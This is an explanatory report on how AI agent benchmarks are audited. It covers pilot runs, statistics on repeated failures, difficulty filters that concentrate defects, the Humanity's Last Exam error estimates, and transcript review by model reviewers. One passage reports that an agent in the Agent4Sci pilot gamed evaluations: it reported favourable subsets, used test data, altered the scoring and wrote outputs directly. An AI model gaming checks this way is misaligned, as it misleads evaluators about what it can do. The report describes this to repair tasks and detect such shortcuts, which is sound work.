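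Reviewers can also easily miss details in tests that they only read. For *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two researchers rechecked the SWE-bench tasks on which all three reviewers had agreed. Out of about 660 tasks whose tests everyone had approved, they removed 148, or 22%, mainly because the tests demanded an exact error message that the issue doesn't give. The scikit-learn task has this defect, and OpenAI had explicitly warned its reviewers about it. A developer who had written a fix with a differently worded message would have seen the test fail at once. Some of the 148 will have been dropped from the benchmark for other reasons, but audits in 2026 found more defective tasks among the final 500.

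The calculation for three reviewers is too optimistic because reviewers, like solvers, share blind spots. No rule for combining their verdicts can catch an error that all of them miss.

Loose graders are even harder to spot by reading. OpenAI asked reviewers whether all reasonable solutions would pass the tests, so a test that accepts almost anything could earn a 0. Reviewers could report such a test only under "other issues". The 61.1% figure therefore measures false rejection and gives almost no information about false acceptance. The expert committee for Agents' Last Exam had to look for graders that are too generous, but Zhang and colleagues still confirmed defects in about a third of the graders they tested. The one that compares five totals looks thorough when read, and its weakness becomes obvious only when someone runs a wrong attempt.

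Terminal-Bench 2 is a partial exception, because reading did find problems that earlier reviewers had missed. jonathanpgabor gave the model Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instruction, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate how well the tests covered the task. It gave 15 tasks a low rating. jonathanpgabor then looked more closely and found that two were false alarms and ten had real problems; the other three were too specialised for jonathanpgabor to judge. In one task, the agent must recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the current version, but finished copies of the files were in a folder it could open, and the tests checked only the files' contents. In another, the reference solution accepted some internet addresses that the instruction ruled out. Three hours of review and a cheating agent had not caught these problems, perhaps because the reviewers concentrated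 on other risks. The team has since released a repaired version.

The material that outside experts review may also differ from what the builders release. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems, many of them from the contest site Codeforces. Its paper describes how top competitors on Codeforces vet every problem and add tests until no wrong solution they can think of passes. But jonathanpgabor found that the benchmark's public files contain a different set of tests, some of which let incorrect solutions pass.

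It is often practical for reviewers to attempt a task as well as read it. Reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take a developer less than 15 minutes to fix, while a review takes about an hour. For each of those tasks, one of the three reviewers could have written a fix before seeing the developers' version, then run the tests on it. For the 45 tasks estimated to take more than an hour, where reviewers objected most often, an attempt would have taken longer than the review.

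## How do pilot runs with frontier models expose faulty tasks?

In a pilot run, AI agents attempt the tasks using the environment and grader planned for the release. Builders who could afford only two or three human solvers per task can get dozens of attempts from agents. Agents also try approaches that no author or reviewer thought of, so pilots are good at exposing leaks and brittle tests. But a failure can come from the agent, the task or the machine, so pass rates are mostly useful for choosing which tasks to examine.

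### Running the pilot

A thorough pilot has six steps:

1. Choose several models, some strong and some weak, and at least two agent programs, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it.
2. Run each task several times with each combination, from a clean copy of the environment.
3. Set aside the runs that failed for technical reasons, such as a crashed server, and repeat them.
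4. Sort the tasks by which models passed them and how often.
5. Read the transcripts, the full records of what the agents did, for tasks with an odd pattern.
6. Repair the faulty tasks and run them again, or remove them.

Using a second agent program in pilot runs helps because a failure caused by a missing tool looks like one caused by a lack of ability. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected examples from published agent records. On some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often raised scores by over 10%.

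The third step can be difficult because some technical failures are hard to recognize. Anthropic warns that runs can fail together because they share a limit, such as too little memory. If eight runs fail for the same reason, they are one piece of evidence about the task, and builders who count them as eight will be far too confident.

Some failures could go in either category. In Agent4Sci, a set of 25 tasks in which agents improve scientific machine-learning models, the agent must save its best model so that the builders can score it. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating ML for Science* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro left a usable model after the first run on 13 of the 20 benchmarks the tasks come from. It needed two runs on four of the others, three runs on two, and five runs on one. The team repeated each run until there was a model to score, and acknowledges that this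 probably makes Gemini look better than it is. Repeating runs is the right choice for a pilot, since a missing file is little evidence of whether the task is sound, but failing to save the model should arguably count as a failure in a final score.

Refusals also need their own category. Many graders record a model that declines a task as having failed it, although the model never tried.

### What eight failures in a row prove

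If an agent passes a task with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, it fails all of *n* runs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A sound task that an agent passes 5% of the time will fail all of 8 runs with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, builders need 59 runs, the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05.

| True pass rate | Chance that all 8 runs fail | Runs needed for a 95% chance of one pass |
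|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 299 |
| 5% | 66% | 59 |
| 20% | 17% | 14 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 5 |

A task that the model has never passed may therefore well be solvable. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 draft tasks are unsolvable, and that the model passes another 300 on 5% of runs and the remaining 600 on half of runs. After 8 runs per task, it will have failed every time on about 301 tasks, only a third of which are unsolvable. After 59 runs per task, the never-passed group shrinks to about 115, of which 87% are unsolvable. Builders can get the same result with about 23,000 runs instead of 59,000 if they give the 51 extra runs only to the 301 tasks that the model never passed in the first 8.

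Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is usually broken if a frontier model fails it on every one of many trials, such as 100. A hundred failures out of 100 rule out, with 95% confidence, a pass rate above about 3%. But the task could be very hard rather than broken, and which is more likely depends on how hard the builders meant the tasks to be. The rule is therefore more useful for a company testing whether its product can do ordinary jobs than for a benchmark designed to be beyond current models.

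In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research tasks, twelve agents each tried every task once, and all twelve failed the same 16 of the 48 tasks. If every agent had a 5% chance of passing a sound task, all twelve would still fail it 54% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because models tend to fail on the same tasks. The builders made each task by deleting a paper's contribution from its code and using the deleted code as the standard to reach, so at least one solution meets that standard. This makes difficulty a more plausible explanation for the failures, although an instruction could still leave out something the paper's researchers knew.

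### What each pattern suggests

| Pattern | Possible fault | Innocent explanation | An edge case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never passed | Broken environment, wrong reference solution or strict grader | The task is very hard | A website has changed since the author recorded the answer |
| Always passed | Loose grader, or an answer within the agent's reach | The task is easy | The grader's tolerance is so wide that a rough guess passes |
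| Passed by weak models but not strong ones | The grader rewards a simple mistake | Luck | The author rounded too early and the grader rejects the exact result |
| Different results on identical runs | Unstable grader or environment | Agents vary | The work takes about as long as the time limit |
| Passed by an unintended route | Leak or loophole | A valid method that the author didn't expect | The answer is online and the agent has internet access |

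When no model passes a task, the builders first rerun the reference solution in the pilot's environment. If it passes, they look at where the agents' attempts failed. When every model fails the same single check and passes all the others, the check may demand something the instruction doesn't mention. Failures at many different points are more typical of a hard task.

On web tasks, agents may fail even though the reference solution still passes. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It can block an agent that could otherwise have completed the task. If the site added the puzzle after the author checked the task, only a run by an agent will reveal the problem.

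Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) used low pass rates to choose which requests experts should check in *MCP-AgentBench*. The benchmark has 600 requests that agents answer with online tools, such as search or data services. A language model attempted each request several times, and a second model judged the attempts. When the share of passes fell below a cut-off, an expert worked out why, then reworded the request, corrected an answer that a model had written, or wrote a new answer.

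This focuses human effort on requests that the models often fail, but it leaves requests with high pass rates mostly to the models. If the model misreads a request in the same way each time and the judge agrees, the request gets a high pass rate and no expert diagnoses it. Guo and colleagues don't publish the number of attempts or the cut-off, so readers can't tell how many borderline requests escaped diagnosis. They also recorded the answers to time-sensitive requests as they stood on the day of annotation, so an agent that looks up the correct current figure a year later could fail.

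**Always passed.** A task that every model passes on every run might simply be easy. The builders can find out by taking away something the agent should need. SkillGenBench tests whether models can turn code or long documents into a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for another agent. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, describe three trial runs for each draft task:

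- A strong model attempts the task without the source documents. A pass rate of 20% or more sends the task back, because the model can evidently manage from general knowledge.
- The model tries again with all the documents. A pass rate of 50% or more sends the task back as too easy.
- The model attempts it with a reference skill that the builders have refined using the test results. If it still fails, the task goes back as unrealistic or too hard.

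The first run checks whether tasks are valid, while the second selects them by difficulty, which has side effects. The third doesn't separate hard tasks from impossible ones. The reliability of all such cut-offs depends on the number of runs. If builders measured a 20% cut-off with five runs, a task would need only one pass to meet it, and a task with a true pass rate of 10% would do so 41% of the time.

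People then reviewed 678 candidates and kept 187, or 27.6%. They checked whether the task was clear and moderately difficult, whether a program could grade it, whether the tests covered unusual cases, and whether anything gave away the answer. The models' trial runs came before this review, so the pilot evidently left a great deal for people to find. The 491 rejections aren't a count of defects, however, because some concerned difficulty and some tasks returned after repairs.

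**Weak models pass but strong ones fail.** This is probably the most informative pattern, because difficulty can't explain it. The METR tasks that required agents to exceed the stated score showed this pattern. Rounding can produce it too. Suppose the instruction asks for the total balance of the 500 customers, and the author's script rounds each balance to a whole dollar before adding. A weaker model rounds the same way and passes. A stronger one adds the exact amounts and rounds only the total, so its answer differs by a few dollars, and a grader that allows an error of one dollar rejects the better answer.

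With few runs, a weaker model will often pass tasks that a stronger one fails, purely by chance. If the weaker model passes 30% of the time and the stronger one 60%, and each runs once, this will happen on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of sound tasks. The chance that the stronger model fails a sound task eight times in a row is below one in 1,000, so a task that it fails in all eight runs and the weaker model passes is worth checking closely.

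Guessing also helps weak models. An agent can get a yes-or-no question right half the time by chance, so *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines several questions into one task and requires every answer to be correct. With ten such questions, a guesser would pass about once in 1,000 attempts.

Kirgis and colleagues used records from 13 models to find tasks in the airline part of τ-bench that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. They used these tasks to develop questions for reviewing all 50 tasks. AI judges applied the questions, and people then checked every task by hand. Half of the tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Another team had independently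 found many of the same faults.

When Kirgis and colleagues left out the 25 faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that a model passed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The evidence that those tasks were faulty comes from the manual check, not from this rise. The two averages imply a score of only 1.6% on the tasks left out, and removing any 25 tasks with a score that low would have raised the average just as much, even if all of them were sound.

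Agents make different choices each time, so repeated runs of the same task normally produce a mix of passes and failures. To check whether the grader also varies, builders can save one finished attempt and grade it several times. If the verdict changes, the grader is faulty. If it doesn't, they can compare a passing run with a failing one to look for where they diverge.

In the timeout case, the two runs do the same work. A program that takes between nine and eleven minutes will sometimes finish within a ten-minute limit and sometimes not, depending on how busy the machine is. Kirgis and colleagues report that small gains in efficiency changed scores greatly where time limits interrupted the agents. They treat a tight limit as a problem whatever the benchmark is for. If the benchmark is meant to measure general ability, the limit makes the score a poor measure of it. If the benchmark measures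 what an agent can do within a fixed budget, the score may be right for that budget but a poor guide to performance in real use.

This group can also include ambiguous tasks. If agents sort the customer records by name in 70% of runs and by joining date, newest first, in the other 30%, and only the date order passes, the task has a pass rate of 30% and looks like a good, moderately hard one. A builder who reads the failed runs will find that the records are correctly sorted by name.

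An agent can pass a task by an unintended route, and the pass rate won't show it. In Agent4Sci's pilot, Zhong and colleagues gave an agent 12 tasks from five published benchmarks, with the original papers, code and data, and asked it to improve each result. In five of the 12, the agent gamed the evaluation severely. It reported only favourable parts of the test, used test data it should not have used, changed how the score was calculated, or wrote in the outputs directly. These runs would have looked like successes if judged by their reported scores.

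Zhong and colleagues don't attribute this to bad intent. The published code often lacked a clear definition of the score or a fixed split between training and test data, so the agent had room to choose. Before using the tasks, the team rebuilt them by reproducing each published result, then fixing the data split and moving the test set out of the agent's reach. A separate agent now scores the results, and another reads the transcripts. In the main runs, the transcript reviewers flagged no misconduct.

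### Reading the transcripts

Builders read the transcripts of pilot runs to check whether failures were fair and successes were earned. Anthropic considers a failure fair if the reader can tell what the agent got wrong and why. Running four models eight times each on 100 tasks produces 3,200 transcripts, some hundreds of steps long, so most teams will need models to read them first.

In guidance published in November 2025, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, recommends starting with reviewer models that are too suspicious. They might flag every internet search, or every successful solution that differs from the expected one. People then read the flagged passages and use the false alarms to refine the rules. This is quicker if the model gives the number of each suspicious message. A lenient reviewer would be harder to correct, because nobody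 would see what it had missed.

CAISI also uses several reviewer models. When they disagree about a transcript, the rule they are applying is often unclear, so the team rewrites it. The reviewers did better when they were given examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and when they were told whether the attempt had passed, which they struggled to determine themselves. Giving them the intended solution also helped, especially on security puzzles, where they had been mistaking legitimate methods for shortcuts.

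Although there is a case for hiding the solution from human solvers, a reviewer looking for shortcuts needs to see it in order to notice when an attempt departs from the expected route. Showing the solution is riskier when a reviewer is deciding whether a failed attempt was really correct, because it makes other answers look wrong. Kirgis and colleagues showed their judges the answer but withheld the grader's verdict so that it couldn't sway them.

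A flagged passage still needs interpretation. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. They ask whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. A file containing the answer doesn't invalidate a run if the agent never opened it, but the builders should still remove the file because the next model may open it. Where possible, Shao and colleagues also compare scores on the same task with and without the shortcut to measure how much it raised the score.

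Testing the reviewers on transcripts with known answers is also worthwhile. Zhong and colleagues ran reviewers from three model families on the five pilot tasks with known gaming, and each reviewer caught all five. People also agreed with the verdicts in 15 reports on clean runs. These results are encouraging, but the five cases were severe and the team had already spotted them, and 15 correct reports out of 15 are compatible with an error rate of up to 18%.

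### Repairing, rerunning and removing tasks

Reading the transcripts usually shows how to fix a faulty task. CAISI found that its own instructions for CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, were too broad. They forbade looking up any more information about a security hole, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code and study it. The new rule allows agents to download and study the code but still forbids looking up ready-made attacks. CAISI also added a rule that an agent must use the specified hole and will fail if it causes the same damage another way. CAISI advises stating all the rules that the evaluators mean to enforce and no others. The clearer instructions also reduced the reviewers' false alarms.

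If the builders fix only the grader, they can regrade the attempts they saved. They need new runs if they change the instruction or the environment, because agents might then behave differently. They should also test the reference solution and the deliberately wrong attempts from self-review again, since a grader loosened to accept one correct answer may start accepting wrong ones.

Removing a task makes sense when its builders have found a fault they can't repair with reasonable effort. METR (2026) revised the tasks it uses to measure how long a job AI agents can complete. It changed or removed tasks mostly because the description was confusing, the task was easy to pass by a shortcut, or the scoring had errors. It also increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, by adding tasks that had missed the original set and later passed its quality checks.

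The hardest tasks to decide on are those that no model passes and in which nobody can find a fault. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents follow long company policies, says its revisions aim to ensure that a failure reflects a real error by the model. The builders can't show this from the pilot alone if no model has ever passed the task. A skilled person can settle the matter by solving the task once without seeing the answer, so these tasks are a good use of a skilled person's time. If that isn't possible, the builders can keep the task and label it as unconfirmed until a later model's success or a later complaint decides the question.

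## What happens to a benchmark when tasks are kept or dropped by model results?

Builders use pilot results to find defects and to select tasks by difficulty. To find defects, a person reads each task with an odd result and decides what to do with it. To select by difficulty, builders keep or drop tasks based on the results alone. Many keep only the tasks that current models fail, because a benchmark that models already solve can't measure further progress. Others drop every task that no model solves, assuming that most of these are broken. Either rule saves a lot of reading, but it changes how many of the released tasks are defective and which models score well.

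### How a difficulty filter concentrates defects

Models fail unsolvable tasks, so a filter that keeps failures keeps all of these while removing many sound tasks. Suppose that a share *e* of the drafts is impossible to pass, and that the filter model passes a sound draft with probability *p*. After one run per task, the failures consist of the defective drafts, *e*, and the sound drafts that the model failed, (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*). This gives:

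defective share among failures = *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*))

With 1,000 drafts, 10% of them defective:

| Filter model passes | Sound drafts kept (of 900) | Defective drafts kept (of 100) | Defective share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of sound drafts | 720 | 100 | 12% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 80% | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |

The draft tasks are equally good in every row. Builders who audit their drafts, find defects in 10% and then filter with a strong model would be wrong to report a 10% defect rate for the finished benchmark. They need to audit a sample of the tasks they kept.

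The formula assumes that one model runs once per task, that *p* is its average pass rate on the sound drafts, and that it never passes a defective one. With several filter models, the chance that all of them fail a sound draft replaces 1 − *p*. If two models each pass 80% of sound drafts and fail independently, that chance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and the defective share rises from 36% to 74%. Real models tend to fail the same tasks, so the true share would lie between 36% and 74%.

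Models sometimes pass defective tasks because they make the same mistake as the author or read the task the same way. If a model passes 20% of 100 defective drafts and 80% of 900 sound ones, and the benchmark keeps only the tasks the model fails, 80 defective and 180 sound drafts remain. The defective share rises from 10% to 31%. But this filter tends to remove tasks with loose graders, because models pass them more often than sound tasks.

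In a finished benchmark, too, defective tasks make up a larger share of failures as models improve and solve more of the sound tasks. Often-failed tasks are therefore a good place to look for defects, as OpenAI did in a later audit of 138 of them.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company. It is a question-and-answer benchmark, not an agent benchmark. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions, on subjects from Roman inscriptions to the bones of hummingbirds. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organisers' final paper, describes the stages:

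1. The writer submits a question with its answer and an explanation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempt it, and two more models join them if it has no image. A question with an exact answer goes forward only if every model fails. On a multiple-choice question, one model may be right, to allow for lucky guesses. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions.
2. One to three reviewers with a graduate degree in the field give feedback, and the writer improves the question. About 6,000 candidates came out of this stage.
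3. Organisers and expert reviewers approve the best questions, some for the public set and others for a private one.

The organisers also ran two audits before release, in which students from leading US universities fully solved a sample of 200 questions. After the first audit, the organisers removed or revised other questions with similar faults. After release, they offered rewards for reporting errors.

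The expert reviewers mainly checked whether a question fitted the guidelines. According to the preprint of the same work, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers didn't have to verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes. So for most questions, the correctness of the answer depended on the question's writer alone.

The writers had a strong incentive to produce questions that the models would fail. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for anyone with an accepted question. Writers found out at once whether the models had failed, but might not learn until much later that their own answer was wrong. They could keep changing a question until the models' answers no longer matched theirs, which could happen because theirs was wrong.

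About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the model check. If questions with wrong reference answers always passed, their share grew by a factor of 70,000/13,000, or about 5.4. An error rate of 3% among the attempts would then have become 16% among the questions that reached the reviewers. This is a rough estimate, since writers could submit several versions of one question.

### How many HLE answers are wrong

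FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for literature research, compared some of the answers with published papers in 2025, and The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported the result. The organisers responded with a review of their own. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, then examined and revised the whole benchmark. The estimates cover different questions and count different things:

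| Checked by | Questions covered | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Peer-reviewed evidence directly conflicts with the answer | 29% ± 3.7 |
| Organisers, audit | Sample of the public set, all subjects | Experts disagree with the answer after discussion | 15.4% |
| Organisers, later review | A biology, chemistry and health subset | Experts disagree after discussion | about 18% |
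| Organisers, same review | The same subset | One expert dissents | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Experts changed the question, answer or explanation | 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

The 29% applies only to HLE's biology, medicine and chemistry questions without images, because FutureHouse left out those with images. The three subjects make up 18% of the benchmark, or about 450 questions, including those with images. Mathematics makes up 41%, and its answers are often easier to verify. The version also matters, since Scale Labs lists 3,000 questions on its page and the final set has 2,500.

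Most of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from whether one expert's objection is enough to count against a question, a choice OpenAI also faced with SWE-bench. If one objection is enough, the organisers' own figure is 25%, just below FutureHouse's range. The organisers argue for using several reviewers and letting the question's writer reply. In several of their cases, one reviewer knew of an important source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. They also say that some answers come from the writer's own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

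These points are fair for answers that the literature doesn't mention, but FutureHouse counted answers that the literature contradicts. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the answer given is oganesson. That answer seems impossible to defend, because researchers have made only five atoms of oganesson, predict that it would be a solid, and don't count it as terrestrial matter in published tables.

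Another, more debatable question asks what adult snakeflies, a kind of insect, have been recorded eating, and its answer is nectar. The question's writer ruled out several options because they name species from New Zealand, where the writer believed no snakeflies had been found. FutureHouse found no record of snakeflies eating nectar. The question asks about records, so nectar shouldn't count as correct just because it may be the most plausible option.

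FutureHouse has published a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions that passed its checks. Some of the questions it left out were merely hard to confirm, so the number left out isn't a count of errors.

### What HLE-Verified changed

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba had outside experts judge each question, answer and explanation separately. AI models also attempted every question eight times. In-house reviewers then weighed the evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to the faulty questions that seemed repairable, and the in-house experts decided on the final versions. Another 689 questions remained uncertain because they required specialist knowledge or sources that the team lacked, or because the experts disagreed.

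Not all of the 1,143 revisions corrected a wrong answer. Some changed only the explanation, which has no effect on scores, and others repaired notation. The published scores can be used to estimate how many questions had changes that could affect results. On the text-only questions, GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up 9.95/38.04 = 26% of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore had a change that could affect the score, though some of these changes were only to formatting.

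One corrected question is about speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts text and a slower one accepts or rejects each piece. Solvers must give the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because different hardware routines round numbers slightly differently. The new answer is exactly 1, which follows from the algorithm. A model that answered from the theory would have failed the original question, which made the question more likely to pass a filter that kept those models failed. An engineer could still defend the old answer, so the question arguably needed a clearer instruction as much as a new answer.

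The higher scores are weaker evidence for the corrections than they look. Models flagged suspicious questions and suggested some of the repairs, so the new answers may favour what models tend to say. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it. Models also got between 8% and 20% of these questions right before the revision, so the concentration formula's assumption that they never pass a defective question isn't quite true.

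### Dropping the tasks that no model solves

The opposite rule removes unsolvable tasks very effectively. Suppose that agents make twelve attempts at each of 1,000 drafts, which consist of:

- 60 unsolvable tasks
- 40 tasks with a loose grader
- 800 sound tasks that some agent will pass
- 100 very hard sound tasks, with a 5% chance of a pass on each attempt

All twelve attempts fail on the 60 unsolvable tasks and on about 54 of the very hard ones, since 0.95¹² = 0.54. The builders drop these 114 tasks and keep 886. This cuts the defective share from 10% to 4.5%, but it also removes more than half of the very hard tasks. All 40 tasks with loose graders remain, because agents pass them and they therefore appear sound.

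| Type of task | Keep only tasks that models fail | Drop tasks that no model solves |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | Stays | Goes |
| Loose grader | Usually goes | Stays |
| Ambiguous | Stays if the models miss the author's reading | Stays if any attempt hits on it |
| Sound and easy | Goes | Stays |
| Sound and very hard | Stays | Often goes |

The task with the customer records can meet both rules. If agents pass it 30% of the time, a single attempt usually fails, so the task counts as difficult. At least one of eight attempts passes 94% of the time, and the task then counts as solvable.

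People may manage a task that every model fails. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* reports a small trial on 16 deliberately hard cases about hearing disorders. On 11 of these, all four models made a critical error on the first question. Two audiologists answered the same 11 without reference material and made no critical errors. Dropping every case that the models got badly wrong would have removed the clearest evidence of a gap between the models and the professionals. However, the audiologists' average score was only 68, so they avoided critical errors without fully matching the reference answers.

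Some analysts keep only the tasks that some models solve and others don't. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) describes a rescoring of SWE-bench Verified on the tasks that some, but not all, of the top 20 systems had solved. The scores spread out and three neighbouring pairs among the top 30 swapped places, but statistical tests still couldn't separate any neighbouring pair. The scores spread out mostly because the same differences were divided by fewer tasks. A system that solves ten more tasks than another leads by 2 percentage points on 500 tasks and by 5 on 200, but the evidence for its lead is the same.

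### Why the filter model scores badly, and better on a rerun

A difficulty filter also puts the model used for filtering at a disadvantage. For example, two equally good models, A and B, might each always pass 400 of 1,000 sound tasks, pass another 200 half the time, and never pass the remaining 400. Their strengths are unrelated, so the tasks A does best on are no easier for B than the others.

The builders run model A once and keep the tasks it fails. These are the 400 it never passes and about 100 of the 200 it passes about half the time. A's score on these 500 tasks starts at 0% because the builders kept only tasks it failed. On a second run, A passes about 50 of the 100 and scores about 10%, although it hasn't improved. B scores its usual 50%.

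The rise from 0% to 10% is regression to the mean. The filter kept some tasks that A failed by chance, and A solves some of those on a second run. The remaining 40-point gap comes from selecting tasks that A can't do. If B had exactly A's strengths, it would also score 10%. Real pairs of models fall somewhere in between, and closely related models are likely to be nearer 10%.

In HLE, the four main models used to filter questions scored higher when they were rerun. They had failed nearly every question at submission, but on the finished set GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The organisers attribute this to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small changes close to zero are weak evidence of progress. These scores don't show how large the filter's lasting bias is. DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the filter, scored 8.5%, but this covers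 only the text-only questions, and the difference from o1 is well within the margin of error.

Li measured the bias with stored results from many models on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. He drew random panels of models, kept the tasks that fewer than half of a panel solved, and compared each member's score with what it would have been if an outside model had replaced it on the panel. A member's result affects whether a task is kept only when the other members leave the panel one solve short of the cutoff. The task is then kept if the member fails it and dropped if the member solves it. A model's own result can therefore never raise its score, as long as the same answers are used to select the tasks and to calculate the score.

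Models on a panel of 8 lost an average of 4.07 points, compared with 0.39 on a panel of 96, because one model's vote rarely decides whether a large panel keeps a task. Much of the loss was tied to the specific answers used as votes. When Li scored the same models on answers to a different wording of the tasks, the loss on a panel of 8 was 1.24 points. A fresh run therefore corrects part of the bias, but panel members remain at a disadvantage.

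The filter can also affect models that were not on the panel. When half of an eight-model panel came from one line of models, other models in that line lost 0.66 points more than unrelated models. Li found a similar pattern in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a general-knowledge test. Its builders removed questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly, and four of the eight were Llama 2 models. Among 154 systems, 36 pairs reliably changed order on the remaining questions, and in every pair the system that fell behind descended from Llama 2. A human review also removed some questions, so the panel may not be the only cause.

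A filter can instead favor the models used in it, if it keeps tasks they already handle correctly. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, keeps only harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused. Refusing is also the safe response, so these families might have an advantage. The paper compared them with three outside models and found that only two of the families scored clearly higher, both already known for safety. This is evidence against a large advantage for all five, but three outside models are too few to rule out a smaller one.

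### Adversarial filtering before agent benchmarks

Well before today's agents, researchers used models to make tests harder, a practice called *adversarial filtering*. Some removed examples that a model answered easily. Others replaced wrong answer options that a model could identify as wrong, or asked people to write examples until the model got one wrong. They did this partly to remove defects, because models had been using accidental clues in the wording instead of understanding the question.

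In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang and colleagues filtered several language tests against one model at a time and compared the resulting rankings. The tests became harder for every model, especially after filtering with a strong one, but the rankings depended on which model was used as the filter. A model ranked lower when the filter model shared its pretrained base. On two of the tests, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, so the rankings were distorted but still informative.

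Filtering tasks against one model may also leave clues that other models can use. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes legal multiple-choice questions that researchers filtered until Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer only 20.4% of them correctly from the answer options alone. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still answered 51.5% correctly that way. The filter had removed the clues that Haiku used but left many that a stronger model could use, so builders who retested only Haiku would have wrongly concluded that the benchmark was fixed.

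### Which remedies work

The most direct remedy for concentrated defects is to have a person try every task that the models fail, without seeing the answer. In the example with 1,000 drafts and a filter model that solves 80% of the sound ones, 280 drafts remain, 100 of them defective. If an expert can solve 60% of the remaining sound tasks, the builders can confirm 108. Of the other 172, 100 are defective and 72 are sound but too hard for that expert. A second, independent expert would confirm about 43 more.

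Having people confirm the tasks that models fail produces a much cleaner benchmark, but many of the hardest tasks have to be dropped or labelled as unconfirmed. It is also expensive, since these tasks tend to take people longest. HLE's organisers paid for full solutions to two samples of 200 questions each, and the same check on all 13,000 questions would have been over 30 times as much work. Having people review the tasks before filtering by model results would not help much, because tasks with defects that the reviewers missed would make up a larger share of those the filter keeps.

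Using filter models that nobody intends to rank removes the bias from a model's own vote, but it doesn't remove defective tasks, since every model fails an unsolvable task. Models related to the filter models may still be at a disadvantage. Builders also usually want to rank the strongest models, which are the best at finding easy tasks, so leaving them out of the filter keeps more easy tasks in the benchmark. One compromise is to use a large panel of models from many developers and report its members' scores separately. In Li's trials, a larger panel reduced the effect of a model's own vote but not the effect of its relatives' votes.

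Publishing what the filter removed, and why, lets others estimate the damage, though it doesn't repair any tasks. The HLE organisers report how many questions were left after each stage, but not how many they rejected as wrong, unclear, too easy or less interesting. For MMLU-Pro, Li couldn't separate the panel's effect from the human review's, because the builders hadn't published the votes or marked which step removed each question. He recommends naming the filter models, stating the rule and how it treats ties, and keeping every model's result on every task.

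The most useful record for an agent benchmark would give the number of tasks removed for each reason: unsolvable, ambiguous, wrongly graded, too easy, or unsolved by any model. It would also separate the defects that people confirmed from those they only suspected.

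## Can AI models do the checking?

An AI model can read all the parts of a task within minutes, usually for less than a dollar, and such audits have found defects that several rounds of human review missed. They also produce many false alarms, so a defect that a model reports is only suspected until a person has examined the evidence or a run has shown the grader giving a wrong verdict. In the most convincing audit so far, from November 2026, models wrote alternatives to the reference solutions and ran the tests on them.

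### How an automated auditor works

To check a task, the auditor first needs its instruction, environment, reference solution and grader, which every benchmark stores differently. Wang and colleagues ran a tool called Auto Benchmark Audit on 168 benchmarks. One agent downloads the benchmark, works out how its files are organised and records where the parts of each task are. A second agent then opens those files and looks for problems.

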